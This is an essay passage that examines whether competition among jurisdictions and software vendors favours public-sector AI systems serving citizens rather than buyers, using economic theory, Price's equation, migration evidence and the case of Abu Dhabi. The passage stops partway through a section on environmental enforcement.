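# Does competition among governments and vendors favour AI systems that govern in citizens' interest?

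## What is the claim, and what must be true for it to hold?

Governments use software to help decide who gets a benefit, which tax returns to inspect and which streets the police should patrol, and more and more of that software uses artificial intelligence. A public-sector AI system is software that uses AI or automated rules to make, prepare or enforce a government's decisions about people. For example, a welfare office might use a program that reads each application, approves most of them and sends the rest to an investigator. A city might use one that reads complaints about blocked drains and dead streetlights and decides which the repair crew will handle first. In *Algorithmic Governance in the United States*, Dedyaev (2026) compared thirty cases and found that federal agencies mostly used AI for surveillance, enforcement and oversight, while cities mostly used it for everyday services.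 States did some of both, often using software to control access to welfare and health programmes.

AI systems that govern can treat people well or badly, and some writers expect competition to favour the good ones. In the strongest form of this claim, thousands of governments each try something a little different. People and firms gradually move to the places that run well, and voters elsewhere notice and punish governments that lag behind. Those governments then copy or buy what works. Vendors build more of what sells, and the bad systems lose their contracts and disappear. Nobody has to know beforehand which design is best, because competition reveals it.

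### Who holds which part of it

No single author makes the whole chain of argument, but its theoretical core comes from Vanberg and Kerber (1994), in *Institutional Competition Among Jurisdictions*. They argue that a legislator who introduces a new rule is acting on a guess, like a firm that launches a new product. Jurisdictions that guess well attract workers and capital, while those that guess badly lose them and come under pressure to imitate the leaders. The economist Charles Tiebout had earlier described residents choosing towns that suited their existing preferences. Vanberg and Kerber focus more on what everyone learns from the competition, and argue that people learn more when jurisdictions are more varied. Friedman and Taylor (2011), in *Entry Barriers and Innovation in the Market for Governance*, argue more bluntly that competition for residents "sorts good rules from bad", that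 other places copy the best, and that institutions improve over time by individuals' own standards.

Howell (2024), in *Competition in AI Regulation*, applies this to laws about AI. She argues that when an industry is new, nobody knows the best rules for it, so rival sets of rules produce information that a single global standard would suppress. Her evidence is broadband, where the European Union imposed stricter access and neutrality rules than the United States, and its firms invested less, and later, in new fixed-line networks. This shows that rival rules can produce information, but here the information was about investment, which is easy to count and is only part of what a broadband customer cares about. The same faith in rivalry appears in Human Progress' 2025 article *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI—Or a Roadblock?*, which urges nations and American states to compete for AI start-ups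 and the capital behind them but says little about residents.

Samuel Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) comes closest to discussing AI that governs. Hammond expects AI to make slow governments break up or shrink to a few core tasks, while private bodies and small jurisdictions take over much of the rest. His model is the airport, a miniature surveillance state that travellers opt into. Gated communities and private cities would each offer their own bundle of rights and services, including predictive policing and AI arbitration of disputes, and anyone who disliked the bundle could leave. He thinks private providers are easier to trust than governments because they have reputations to protect, competitors and binding contracts. He gives ride-hailing in New York as a small example. Taxis, he writes, went from about 90% of trips to about 10% in five years,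 and the apps' ratings and monitoring replaced much of what a public commission had done.

But ride-hailing is an easy case, because the passenger chooses the car, pays for it and rides in it, and can judge it by the end of the trip. Someone who applies for a disability benefit has no such choice and, if refused, may never learn why.

Hammond calls this outcome the "techno-feudalist timeline". He presents it as the default if government fails to adapt, and would prefer public institutions that change along with AI. He notes that private providers, unlike governments, need not respect people's rights, and he lists this among their advantages. By the 2040s of his scenario, the United States is an "archipelago of micro-jurisdictions with varying degrees of flourishing". Richer neighbourhoods own their own computing clusters, while rural holdouts risk raids by roving militias, and he describes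 this arrangement as unstable. In the Foundation for American Innovation essay, then, competition gives good systems to people who can get into good places, but it doesn't eliminate the bad places, which it would have to do for the optimistic claim to hold.

For vendors, the claim depends on harmful AI losing trust and then market share. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a thesis on city planning in Montréal, describes this view and its limits: residents cannot opt out of their city's systems, purchasing power does not confer legitimacy, and a city that depends on one vendor will struggle to switch.

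### Aligned with the citizen or with the buyer

The claim depends on what "good system" means. AI researchers call a system aligned when it pursues the goals that people want it to pursue, but this definition does not specify which people. Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment in *Aligned with Whom?*. A system has direct alignment when its goals fit those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else, and social alignment when its goals fit those of society, counting the welfare of everybody it affects. The difference between the two consists of externalities, which are effects on people who never agreed to them and are not compensated.

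Two of their examples show the difference. In the first, a man builds a program to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid racial bias, but the program infers race from names and addresses and discriminates anyway. This is a failure of direct alignment because the program does something he didn't want. In the second, a man builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, finds that it is polarising them politically, and keeps using it. The model does exactly what he asked, so the failure is social rather than direct.

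The same split gives two terms for government. A system is buyer-aligned if it does what the purchasing agency or ruler wants, whether or not citizens gain. It is citizen-aligned if it advances the interests of the people it governs, including their interest in outcomes they cannot observe. Citizen alignment is a little narrower than social alignment because it leaves out effects on people the system does not govern. For example, a policing system that pushes burglars into the next town may suit the citizens of the first. Suppose a minister wants a smaller welfare bill and buys software that turns down every doubtful claim. The software may work perfectly, and so be buyer-aligned, while people whose valid claims look doubtful lose benefits they are owed.

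A government buyer's goals often coincide with citizens' interests, as when a city government and its residents both want drains cleared sooner. Korinek and Balwit note that a perfectly altruistic operator would close any gap between the two, but that an altruist who misreads what society wants becomes a dictator. They also suspect that social alignment "may be an afterthought" for whoever creates a system. Vendors compete to please whoever signs the contract, so strong competition among them should fairly reliably produce systems aligned with the buyer. The claim also needs a reason to expect those systems to be aligned with citizens, and competition among the companies that develop the underlying AI models does not automatically provide one.

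### What selection does to an average

Selection is the process by which some systems spread and others disappear because governments adopt and keep them at different rates. It can only happen if the systems vary. Friedman and Taylor are less optimistic about this than their summary of the theory suggests. They argue that old governments have set routines and entrenched interest groups and rarely try anything radical, so most new ideas come from new jurisdictions. Their evidence is the American frontier, where they find that new and young states led in dropping the property, race and sex qualifications for voting. Software should vary more easily than constitutions, since an existing agency can buy a different program. But if a hundred agencies buy the same program from the same vendor, there is no variation to select from. Selection also needs rival systems for the same job, and the variety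 Dedyaev found is mostly between levels of government that do different jobs.

The geneticist George Price, who had earlier worked as a chemist on the Manhattan Project and as a science journalist, found a simple way to write down what selection does to an average. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, explains it for biologists, but it applies to any set of things that become more or less common. For public-sector AI systems, the part that concerns selection is:

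Change in average citizen benefit = Cov(w, z) / mean(w)

Here z is a system's benefit to citizens, and w is the factor by which its use grows over one round of purchases and renewals, so a system with w = 1.2 ends the round with a fifth more use. Mean(w) is the average of w. Cov(w, z), the covariance of w and z, is the average of the product wz minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if more beneficial systems tend to grow faster and negative if they tend to grow more slowly.

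The full equation has a second term, for transmission, which covers changes in a system's benefit as it passes from one user to the next. Leaving it out means assuming that a program does as much good in the tenth city as in the first. This assumption probably favours the optimists' case, since local records and staff differ.

Suppose three systems have equal market shares and benefits of 9, 6 and 3, so the average benefit is 6. They could then grow in two different ways.

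| System | Benefit to citizens | Growth, case 1 | New share, case 1 | Growth, case 2 | New share, case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 0.8 | 27% | 1.2 | 40% |
| B | 6 | 1.0 | 33% | 1.0 | 33% |
| C | 3 | 1.2 | 40% | 0.8 | 27% |
| New average benefit | | | 5.6 | | 6.4 |

In case 1, the average of w times z is (7.2 + 6 + 3.6) / 3 = 5.6. Average growth is 1 and average benefit was 6, so the covariance is 5.6 − 6 = −0.4 and the average benefit falls to 5.6. In case 2, the average of w times z is (10.8 + 6 + 2.4) / 3 = 6.4, so the average benefit rises by 0.4. Competition is equally strong in both cases, because the growth factors are the same three numbers in the opposite order.

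Small changes like these add up. After ten such rounds, the average is about 3.5 in case 1, where the worst system has about 85% of the market, and about 8.5 in case 2. Competition can also shift a lot of business between systems without changing the average. If the market shares of A and C are each multiplied by 1.2 and B's is multiplied by 0.6, the average stays at exactly 6.

None of this predicts which case the world is in. Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition. He cites a critic who compared it to a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team, and replies that a child learning the game does need to know this. To support the claim about AI, an advocate needs to show a positive covariance between growth and benefit to citizens, and evidence that governments or vendors compete hard is not enough to show it.

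Vanberg and Kerber made the same point in words. They wrote that saying the successful survive is empty until someone specifies what brings success, and that whether the survivors are desirable is a separate question. They proposed "citizens sovereignty" as the test of desirability, by analogy with consumer sovereignty in markets. By this test, jurisdictions should respond to the preferences of the people who live in them.

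*The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) builds its account of social selection on Price's definition, and *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) extends his equation to organisations in which people and AI agents work together. In Harré's version, selection acts on performance, and groups that perform better tend to expand. That seems a fair starting point for a firm, but for a welfare agency it leaves open the hard question of whether the agency counts a wrongful refusal as poor performance or as money saved.

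A single number for z is also a simplification, because citizens disagree about what is good for them. At a workshop in Montréal, Mushkani had residents judge the output of two image models, one of which he had tuned on local community groups' preferences for public spaces. Of 2,100 judgments, 700 favoured the tuned model, 300 the original, and 1,100 were neutral. Korinek and Balwit accept that no society can rank every option, and settle for rankings that nearly everyone agrees on. That is enough here, because hardly anyone thinks a welfare system gets better by refusing people who qualify.

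### Feedback, and what the chooser can see

The worst system in case 1 may grow fastest because refusing anything complicated makes it cheap and quick, and the agency sees the cost and the speed. A visible outcome is one that the person choosing a system can observe in time to act on it, such as price or waiting time. A hidden outcome is one that matters to citizens but that the chooser does not observe in time. Wrongful refusals are the standard example. The claimant knows about the refusal, though often not that it was wrong, and the official who renews the contract may see only a shorter queue.

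Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned in a forum exchange whether competition between countries works like natural selection. He was responding to Wei Dai, whose *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019) argued that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do whatever people can, would remove the frictions that keep organisations from growing without limit. Dai added in the comments that rivalry between countries would push them all towards letting one such system run the economy. Shah asked what the countries were competing on, and what would make the less efficient ones vanish. If voters replaced bad governments, he said, then the countries were competing to please voters. Dai answered that countries ultimately compete for influence over the far future. Shah replied that "there aren't any feedback loops for the thing-being-competed-on", so no such selection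 would happen, and governments would have to think the argument through and act on it deliberately.

Wei Dai conceded that he had oversimplified. He said that countries compete for military and diplomatic power and for prestige well before any contest over the far future, and that domestic politics and economics also put pressure on them. This is a decent answer to Shah, since a country does find out when it is losing a war or falling behind economically. But it doesn't help the optimistic claim much, because that feedback selects for power and prestige, and citizens gain only as far as their interests happen to coincide with those.

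Vanberg and Kerber saw a milder form of the problem. They wrote that selection among institutions works through people's perception of success, which can be mistaken, and they assumed that learning would limit the gap between perception and fact. That assumption seems safe for waiting times, but for wrongful refusals it depends on someone going back to check the decisions.

### The links in the chain

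For competition to favour citizen-aligned systems, then, roughly six things have to be true:

1. Citizens or voters can respond. They can leave for another place, or they can vote, complain, protest or sue, and enough of them do it for the government to notice.
2. Governments compete on what citizens value. They might compete for investors or for military strength instead, and Vanberg and Kerber's own list of the means open to them includes export subsidies and restrictions on their citizens' freedom to move.
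3. The relevant outcomes are visible to whoever does the choosing, whether that is a voter comparing two cities or an official comparing two bids.
4. Buyers want citizen benefit. An agency that can see wrongful refusals perfectly well may still like what they do to its budget.
5. Vendors profit from supplying it. If a more accurate system costs more to build and wins no extra contracts, few vendors will build it.
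6. Governments find and remove the systems that fail, even though replacing one vendor's system with another's takes money and time and carries risks of its own.

The claim does not require any government to collapse, which counts in its favour. Vanberg and Kerber observe that social selection works mostly through existing bodies changing how they operate. An agency can change its software far more easily than a country can change its constitution.

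The links can also make up for one another to some extent. An agency whose staff care about claimants may choose well even where nobody can leave and voters aren't paying attention, and angry voters may force a good choice on an agency that doesn't care. It is harder to think of a substitute for visibility. If nobody has counted wrongful refusals, a conscientious official cannot pick the system with the fewest, and angry voters cannot punish anyone for them.

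## Can people discipline governments by moving?

The argument first requires that citizens can respond to bad government, for example by leaving. The standard theory of how leaving could discipline governments comes from *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (Tiebout 1956), an article about American towns and suburbs. Richard Musgrave and Paul Samuelson had argued that no market could settle how much a government should spend on public goods such as parks and policing, because people who understate how much they want a park can still use it while paying less tax. Tiebout accepted this for national governments but thought that towns were different. A family that moves to a suburb with good schools and high taxes shows what it wants and what it will pay, much as a shopper does.

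In Tiebout's model, each town keeps a fixed pattern of taxes and services, and people move until they find one that suits them. Officials don't need to be clever or well-meaning, because residents select among the towns. Tiebout described the towns that draw the right number of residents as "adopted by" the economic system, even though none of them tried to adapt. *The Efficiency and Equity of Tiebout in the United States* (2024) gives a harsher version, in which local governments that waste money or enrich themselves "will be driven out of these markets", just as inefficient firms are.

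Tiebout called his model extreme and listed seven assumptions behind it. The table compares them with the situation of someone claiming a welfare benefit from an American state that uses software to decide claims.

| Tiebout's assumption | The claimant's position |
|---|---|
| People move freely to the community that suits them best | Moving costs money, and the claimant may depend on relatives or doctors nearby |
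| They know how taxes and services differ between places | They may not know that software handled the claim, let alone how often other states' software errs |
| They have many communities to choose from | There are thousands of towns but only fifty states, and a federal system covers them all |
| Jobs tie nobody down, because everyone lives on dividends | The claimant may have no job, but the income comes from the government they would be leaving |
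| Services have no effects outside the community | Wrongful refusals in one state may send people to a neighbouring state's hospitals and shelters |
| Each community has a best size, because something such as land or beach is scarce | Land is scarce, though software can handle extra claims cheaply |
| Communities below that size try to attract residents, and those above it try to shed them | Few governments try to attract people who will claim benefits |

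The third assumption looks safest, but it holds mainly for local governments. The United States has about 90,000 governments, according to *Voting With Your Feet*, the slides for a university course on cities. Most of them are towns, school districts and special-purpose bodies, and moving between two towns in the same state doesn't help someone whose problem is the state's welfare software.

Tiebout himself wrote that the first two assumptions, perfect knowledge and perfect mobility, don't hold in real life, and that the more a move costs, the worse the outcome. He was somewhat reassured by early studies in which people choosing a suburb knew a surprising amount about its taxes and spending. But wrongful refusals are harder to look up than taxes and spending.

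The last assumption is the most damaging here. When people who cost a government money leave, the government can gain from the behaviour that exit is supposed to punish. Suppose a household pays its state $9,000 a year in taxes and uses $6,000 worth of services. If it leaves, the state loses $3,000. A second household, which claims benefits, pays $1,000 and receives $12,000, so the state saves $11,000 if it leaves. Software that refuses valid claims could drive out the second household and lower the taxes of the first.

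The economist Bryan Caplan argues in Bet On It's *Absurdities of the Tiebout Model* that in a pure Tiebout world, no local government could redistribute anything, because whoever it overcharged would leave at once. Poor people would pay more than Bill Gates for unemployment insurance, since they are more likely to need it. Caplan offers this as an argument against the model, because American towns do tax childless people to pay for schools. He has a point, and it weakens both the optimists' and the pessimists' cases, because people who don't move to avoid taxes they get nothing for probably won't move to avoid mediocre software.

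### Those who leave and those who stay

The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes the best case for relying on movement. In *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013), he argues that voters have little reason to inform themselves, because one ballot almost never changes a result. He puts the chance at around one in 60 million in an American presidential election. People choosing where to live get what they choose, so they have good reason to learn about it first. His main historical example is the migration of millions of Black Americans out of the South in the early twentieth century. Many had little schooling and Southern states kept most of them from voting, but they learned about the North from newspapers, labour agents and relatives' letters.

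This is a strong example because the movers were poor. Wages, schools and the risk of violence differed enormously between Mississippi and Chicago, and movers could learn about all of them from a cousin's letter. But a cousin couldn't tell them if one state's fraud software wrongly flagged 2% of claimants and another's flagged 6%. Somin shows that people who might move have a reason to look for information, but the information also has to be available.

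*Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* draws on a survey of more than 500 households to argue that a minority of informed people who shop around can put pressure on governments, and that everyone else benefits. Ordinary markets do work this way. For example, most people who buy a kettle never read a review, but they benefit because the buyers who do read reviews keep bad kettles off the shelf.

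This carries over to government only if the informed minority uses the same service as everybody else. That is plausible for roads and rubbish collection but much less so for welfare, because the people who compare places most carefully before moving are rarely about to claim benefits there. Software also makes it easier for a government to treat residents differently, so a city might give a surgeon a parking permit in seconds and put a cleaner's housing claim through six weeks of checks.

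Another problem, which Albert Hirschman described in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), is that exit can weaken voice. Exit means leaving a place, provider or vendor for another, while voice means trying to change it from within, by voting, complaint, protest or lawsuit. Hirschman had seen the Nigerian railways keep losing freight to lorries, even over long distances where trains should have had the advantage, and yet not improve. He thought managers weren't frightened by losing customers because the government would cover the railway's losses, and the customers who would have complained loudest had already switched to lorries.

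Hirschman saw the same thing in schools. When a public school declines, the parents who care most about quality would fight hardest to fix it, but they are often the first to pay for a private school instead. He also described a "lazy monopoly", whose managers welcome a little competition because it takes away their most troublesome customers.

The option to leave doesn't always weaken complaints. A threat to leave can make a complaint more persuasive, and Hirschman thought that loyalty gives complaints time to work by keeping people around for a while. But losing the people most able to complain matters a lot for automated decisions, because one determined person can sometimes expose an error that affects thousands. Someone who can read a refusal letter closely, find a lawyer and talk to a journalist is also likely to have the money and contacts to go elsewhere. If they go, the agency has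 one fewer difficult case to deal with, and everyone who stays loses a chance to learn what was wrong.

### Land stays where it is

Even if everyone could move for free, governments could still do a good deal against residents' interests. Epple and Zelenitz showed why in *The Implications of Competition among Jurisdictions* (1981). Residents who leave can't take their land with them, so a government can still capture the land's value. David Friedman summarises the argument in a comment that Bet On It reprints: when a government overtaxes people and keeps the money, some of them leave, land values fall, and people stop leaving once the lower land values offset the tax.

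A little arithmetic makes this clearer. What a household gets from living in a town is roughly

w + q − t − r

where w is its income, q is what the town's services are worth to it, t is its tax and r is its rent. Suppose these are $40,000, $10,000, $6,000 and $12,000, so the household ends up with $32,000 worth of living, and other towns offer the same. The town now raises the tax by $2,000 and spends the money on the mayor's friends. Households start to leave and rents drop. When rent reaches $10,000, the household is back to $32,000 and has no reason to go. The town keeps the extra $2,000 per household, and the landlords have paid for it.

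Bad software has the same effect as a bad tax. If it makes services worth $2,000 less to the typical household, rents fall until people are willing to live in the town despite it. So a steady population is poor evidence that a town governs well. When the harm falls on a few people, rents barely change. Software that costs one household in fifty $10,000 lowers the average value of services by only $200, and even this affects rents only if people know about it.

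House prices are often offered as proof that Tiebout was right, but Epple and Nechyba argue in *Fiscal Decentralization* that they also count against his conclusion. Michael Hendrix of the Manhattan Institute points out in Governing's *Why Local Governments Need to Compete to Offer Citizens What They Want* that a house can cost more on the side of the street that belongs to the better school. Epple and Nechyba accept that such differences show people choosing places partly for their services. But if new towns could appear wherever people wanted them, they argue, those towns would offer the same good school and the extra price would disappear. For competition to work fully, the borders or the number of towns would have to change with demand, which they find implausible.

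Calabrese, Epple and Romano find that when communities fund services with property taxes, provision by a single central government is often more efficient than competition among communities. This is because, under competition, poorer households move into richer communities, live in small homes there and so pay little of the tax.

How much a government can take from its residents depends on housing. Where builders can easily add homes elsewhere and owners can let old ones go, a badly run town shrinks, and so does its tax base. Where homes are hard to replace, somebody will live in them at a lower rent and keep paying the tax. Rebecca Diamond tested this in *Housing Supply Elasticity and Rent Extraction by State and Local Governments* (2017). Because expensive and cheap cities differ in many ways, she relied on differences in topography, such as steep slopes and water, which limit building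 but are not created by local governments.

Diamond found that governments in places where housing supply responds less to prices raise more tax revenue. Public employees capture some of it, through higher pay where the law allows collective bargaining and through corruption where it does not. Citizens in these places also pass more laws that limit what elected officials can do, which supports Hirschman's view that people turn to voice where exit is weak. The findings also support a moderate version of Tiebout, since governments more exposed to exit take less. But Diamond's measures are taxes, pay and corruption, all of which cost mobile taxpayers money. They don't show whether governments that face more exit make fewer mistakes with people who pay little tax.

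### How many people move, and what stops the rest

People move away from things they dislike. Banzhaf and Walsh (2008) ran the clearest test in *Do People Vote with Their Feet*, which covers air pollution in urban California between 1990 and 2000. They drew 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, and recorded which were near factories that had to report toxic emissions. For circles that had polluters at the start, gained them or lost them, they compared population changes with those in similar circles nearby, often within the same school district or postcode.

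Circles with polluters at the start ended up with 10–16% fewer people than they would otherwise have had, depending on the statistical model. Circles that gained their first polluter lost 5–9%, and circles that lost all their polluters gained 5–7%. These estimates give almost empty circles the same weight as crowded ones. When Banzhaf and Walsh weighted the circles by population, the first effect shrank to roughly 3–5% in most models, and the gain after polluters left shrank to about 3%. The effect of new polluters was mostly too small to distinguish from zero. In the unweighted models with controls, average household income also grew by $2,000 to $3,000 less in circles that started with polluters, so the places people avoided became relatively poorer.

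This is good evidence for the part of Tiebout's story in which people respond to local conditions by moving, but much weaker evidence for the part in which governments bear the consequences. A family that moves half a mile to get away from a chimney may well keep the same mayor, police and welfare office. The emissions data had also been public since 1989, and the factories were often easy to see or smell.

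In any given year, few people move far enough to change governments. About 3% of Americans moved to another state in 2024, according to census figures in *New Developments in Understanding Why People Don't Move* (Ransom 2026). The United Nations counted 304 million international migrants that year, or 3.7% of the world's population, but this includes everyone living outside their country of birth or citizenship, however long ago they left. Moving to another country in a given year is therefore far rarer than moving to another state.

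Exit may discipline governments even if few people move, since a credible threat to leave may be enough and nobody needs to leave a place that is run well. But incomes and unemployment vary a lot across the United States, and people mostly stay put even when they could earn more elsewhere. Kennan and Walker (2011) studied the moves of young white American men and estimated that moving to another state costs the average mover about $312,000.

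The $312,000 in Kennan and Walker's model is the cost of a move with people's personal reasons for moving left out, and it is far more than anyone pays movers. In the model, each person regularly gets random reasons to prefer one state or another, such as a new partner or a falling-out with the boss. With so many states and years, many people should get a good reason to move, but few do move, so the model needs a very large cost to explain why the rest stay. Howard (2024) points out in *Moving Cost Magnitudes in Moving Cost Models* that the average cost is negative once the personal reasons are counted, because people mostly move when they want to. In Kennan and Walker's own simulations, a payment of $10,000 per move raised the yearly rate of interstate moves from 2.9% to about 4.9%, which would be very surprising if everyone faced a cost of $312,000.

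Howard also shows that such estimates depend on how the researcher divides up time and space. If every house is treated as its own region, the estimated cost of moving is more than five times as high as when there are only two regions, even-numbered houses and odd-numbered ones, though the actual difficulty of moving is the same. The $312,000 figure is therefore best read as a sign that people seldom move and that economists can't predict very well who will. Multiplying it by a population would not show how badly a government may behave.

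Ransom reports a smaller average cost of moving, $54,000, from a survey in which he and two colleagues asked people directly about hypothetical moves. Of those surveyed, 47% called themselves "rooted" where they were, 42% were open to moving if an opportunity arose, and 11% felt "stuck", meaning they wanted to move but couldn't. Rooted people put a far higher price on staying than the others did.

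Those answers suggest different policies. A grant or a cheaper flat might help people who are stuck to move, but it would do little for someone who stays because her mother lives two streets away. She values that attachment highly and can't take it with her, so a government can exploit it much as it exploits land, and can treat her quite badly before she would rather leave.

### The people under the systems

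The people who move are mostly not the people most exposed to automated decisions. Shoag (2019) finds that building restrictions have made America's high-wage places too expensive for workers without a college education, who now move away from the areas that would pay them best. Hendrix believes that remote work has revived competition between local governments by letting people move to another city without changing jobs. But he concedes in *Governing* that the well-educated, the well-off and new families are doing most of the moving, and he expects governments to compete for them partly because they pay so much of the tax.

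Benefit claimants are poorer than average almost by definition, and many are old, ill or disabled. Poor tenants often move, but usually over short distances, and frequently because a landlord or a rent rise forces them to. A claimant who moves to another state generally has to apply again, through that state's system, for any state-run benefit.

People can leave a heavily patrolled neighbourhood if they can afford the rent in a less patrolled one. But people on parole or probation, whom the police already watch most closely, usually need official permission to move to another state. Nobody can escape federal systems by moving to another state, and federal agencies are the ones Dedyaev found using AI mostly for surveillance, enforcement and oversight.

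Immigration is an unusual case because the government decides who may enter and who must leave, and so controls the choice that is supposed to discipline it. This limits even migrants, who ought to be Tiebout's ideal citizens because they have already moved once. An applicant whom software wrongly rejects can apply to another country, but the first government may never notice the loss. Migrants also have little political voice, because only half of the foreign-born population of the United States are naturalised citizens, according to *How Does Allowing Noncitizens to Vote Affect Local Government*, and the rest cannot vote in most elections.

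### Abu Dhabi

Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate of the United Arab Emirates, is about as close as a real government comes to depending economically on people who could live elsewhere. Most of its residents, probably around four in five, are foreign nationals. It also has one of the world's most ambitious plans for AI in government. The plan commits AED13 billion over 2025–2027, according to *Abu Dhabi to be the world's first fully AI-native government*, from the Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi. The Decoder's *Abu Dhabi plans AI-native government with 200 AI systems by 2027* converts this to about $3.5 billion.

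The government plans to introduce more than 200 AI "solutions", digitise and automate all its processes, and run everything on a sovereign cloud (computing that stays under national control). It forecasts that the strategy will add over AED24 billion to the emirate's economy by 2027 and create more than 5,000 jobs. The jobs are meant to support "Emiratisation", the policy of bringing more citizens into the workforce.

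The Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi (2025) counted over 100 AI "use cases" in more than 40 government bodies by 30 September 2025. More than 95% of the government's roughly 30,000 employees had completed AI training, and every body had a chief data and AI officer. The department was about to launch a new version of TAMM, the platform through which residents deal with the government. The department promised software to handle routine approvals and compliance checks, and described AI that watches for events in residents' lives and starts the relevant service before anyone fills in a form. If a "use case" is the same as a "solution", the government was about halfway to its target with more than two years left. The count is over a year old, so it doesn't show how much the government has delivered by late 2026.

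It also shows little about whether residents are better off. The figures are the government's own, and they count systems, staff and money. Neither announcement gives an error rate, a number of successful appeals or the result of an outside evaluation, and the figures for growth and jobs are forecasts. Some of the benefits are probably real, though. A permit that arrives without a form saves time, and the person who gets it can tell. But an automated check can also wrongly flag a shopkeeper, and the announcements don't show how often this happens or how quickly somebody corrects it.

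Some residents of Abu Dhabi can leave more easily than others. A foreign engineer with job offers in Dubai and Singapore can leave fairly easily, so the government has good reason to keep her happy. For a building worker, the alternative may be a much lower wage at home, perhaps with a debt to a recruiter still to pay. Most foreign workers' residence permits depend on having a job, although investors and some professionals can get long-term permits that don't. The government can also threaten to make foreigners leave. Citizens don't face that threat, but they have more to lose by leaving, because housing support and other benefits come with nationality.

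Residents have less influence by speaking up than by moving. A hereditary ruler governs the emirate, and foreigners cannot vote. The country's Federal National Council is an advisory body. Rulers appoint half of its members, and citizens whom the rulers have put on an electoral list choose the other half. The Department of Government Enablement – Abu Dhabi holds community forums called "AI Majalis", which it describes as open spaces for dialogue. Their stated purpose is to prepare people for the digital future and make them aware of responsible AI, and the department mentions no decision that residents have changed by speaking at one.

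Abu Dhabi's government therefore has to satisfy the foreigners it most wants to attract, and may well provide fast and pleasant services as a result. Before moving, those people can compare salaries, taxes, safety and how long a permit takes. They would find it much harder to learn how the same software treats a labourer who cannot afford to go home.

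## Do governments that compete for business lower their standards?

Money and firms can leave a country much more easily than people can, so a government that fears losing either has more reason to please investors than residents. In autumn 1987, West Germany announced a 10% tax on interest, to be deducted before savers were paid. According to the economist Hans-Werner Sinn's *The New Systems Competition* (2002), long-term capital went from a net inflow of DM3 billion in the year before the announcement to a net outflow of DM95 billion in the year after. The government repealed the tax four months after introducing it.

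Sinn argues that competition for capital shifts taxes onto whatever is less mobile. He finds that taxes on labour rose over several decades from 45% of rich countries' tax revenue to nearly 60%. This competition probably explains some of the rise, but his measure includes social insurance contributions, which would have grown with pensions and health care anyway.

Investors and residents often want the same things, such as honest courts and reliable electricity. When they don't, competition may produce a race to the bottom, in which governments (or firms) keep lowering their standards to avoid losing business to each other.

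### Why the market's failures may come back

In *The Selection Principle and Market Failure in Systems Competition*, Sinn (1997) argues that governments mostly took on tasks that private markets had failed to do, which he calls the "selection principle". Making governments compete like firms is therefore likely to bring the same failures back.

One of Sinn's examples is infrastructure. Suppose a port costs €50 million a year to maintain, and each shipping firm that uses it adds €1 million in congestion costs. A country gains from attracting another firm as long as the firm pays more than €1 million, so countries competing for 20 firms will push the tax down towards €1 million per firm. The tax then raises about €20 million, and people who can't leave pay the other €30 million. Sinn calls this "a race below the bottom" because these people, many of them poor, end up subsidising the owners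 of capital, even though the port may still be good.

Sinn's example of bank regulation is closer to the problem of AI. A bank can't lose more than its own capital, so it may take big risks and leave its creditors with much of the loss. Creditors can't easily see how risky a bank is, which is why governments set minimum capital requirements. But if many of the creditors live abroad, a government that relaxes its rules helps its own banks partly at foreigners' expense. Other governments are tempted to do the same, and the result is what he calls "a competition of laxity".

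Governments could lower their standards to attract AI vendors. Looser checks reduce vendors' costs, and if the vendors sell welfare software abroad, the people wrongly refused benefits live in other countries. The argument is weaker when a government buys the software for its own residents, because errors then harm people it is supposed to serve, though it may not need their votes.

Sinn assumes that governments know what is good for their countries and pursue it. Many don't, and the usual reply is that competition would force wasteful governments to improve. Sinn accepts that it would make them copy more successful neighbours, but success here means attracting mobile capital. He compares this to a firm whose managers love nature, which can survive without competition but loses to polluters with lower costs. His answer is good but doesn't settle which effect is larger. If a government is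 corrupt enough, its citizens may gain more from investors' discipline than they lose. Blouin, Ghosal and Mukand (2022) find both effects in a theoretical model, where the threat of sudden capital flight can improve government or "overdiscipline" it.

### Places that stop trying

Both sides of that argument assume that competition puts pressure on every government. Cai and Treisman (2005), in *Does Competition for Capital Discipline Governments?*, show that it may have the opposite effect on places with little to offer. In their model, a region's output is

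F = A × k^α × I^β

where k is the capital invested there, I is what the government spends on infrastructure (including schools and courts), and A measures endowments such as natural resources, location and an educated population. The exponents α and β say how strongly output responds to capital and infrastructure. The government spends the rest of its money on something else, which may be parks for residents or villas for officials.

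When capital can move, governments have an extra reason to build infrastructure, because it attracts investors. Cai and Treisman call this the competition effect. But capital also moves from poorly endowed regions to well-endowed ones, and a road is worth less to a region with fewer businesses to use it. This is the polarisation effect, and it grows with the gap in endowments.

The table shows how infrastructure spending changes when capital becomes free to move. It applies their equations to an invented case with α = 0.4 and β = 0.2, where half the regions are well endowed, half are poorly endowed, and all start with the same amount of capital.

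| Endowments (A) of the better regions | Spending in better regions | Spending in worse regions |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the others | +89% | +89% |
| Twice as high | +147% | +4% |
| Three times as high | +160% | −34% |

The optimists are right about every region when endowments are equal, but when endowments differ threefold, the worse-off regions build less than they would if capital could not leave.

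Cai and Treisman's main illustration is Russia after 1991. Regions that began with better endowments later spent a larger share of their budgets on business infrastructure and developed better market institutions. Moscow, St Petersburg and Samara competed hard for capital, while Tyva and Kalmykia let their infrastructure run down. Cai and Treisman call this evidence suggestive, which is fair, because better-endowed regions may also have had more capable officials.

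The result depends on regions having very different endowments and on infrastructure being most useful where there is already capital. If a region gives up competing, its government may turn to serving its citizens or to robbing them. The model does not distinguish between these outcomes, but which one happens depends on whether residents have some other power over their rulers.

### Pollution inspectors

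American environmental law is a good test of whether governments undercut each other. Federal law sets many of the standards, but states do much of the enforcement and can quietly go easy on a factory. Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how states enforced federal rules on air, water and hazardous waste each year from 1985 to 2000. If states are racing to the bottom, a state should relax its enforcement when its economic competitors are laxer but not tighten it when they are stricter.

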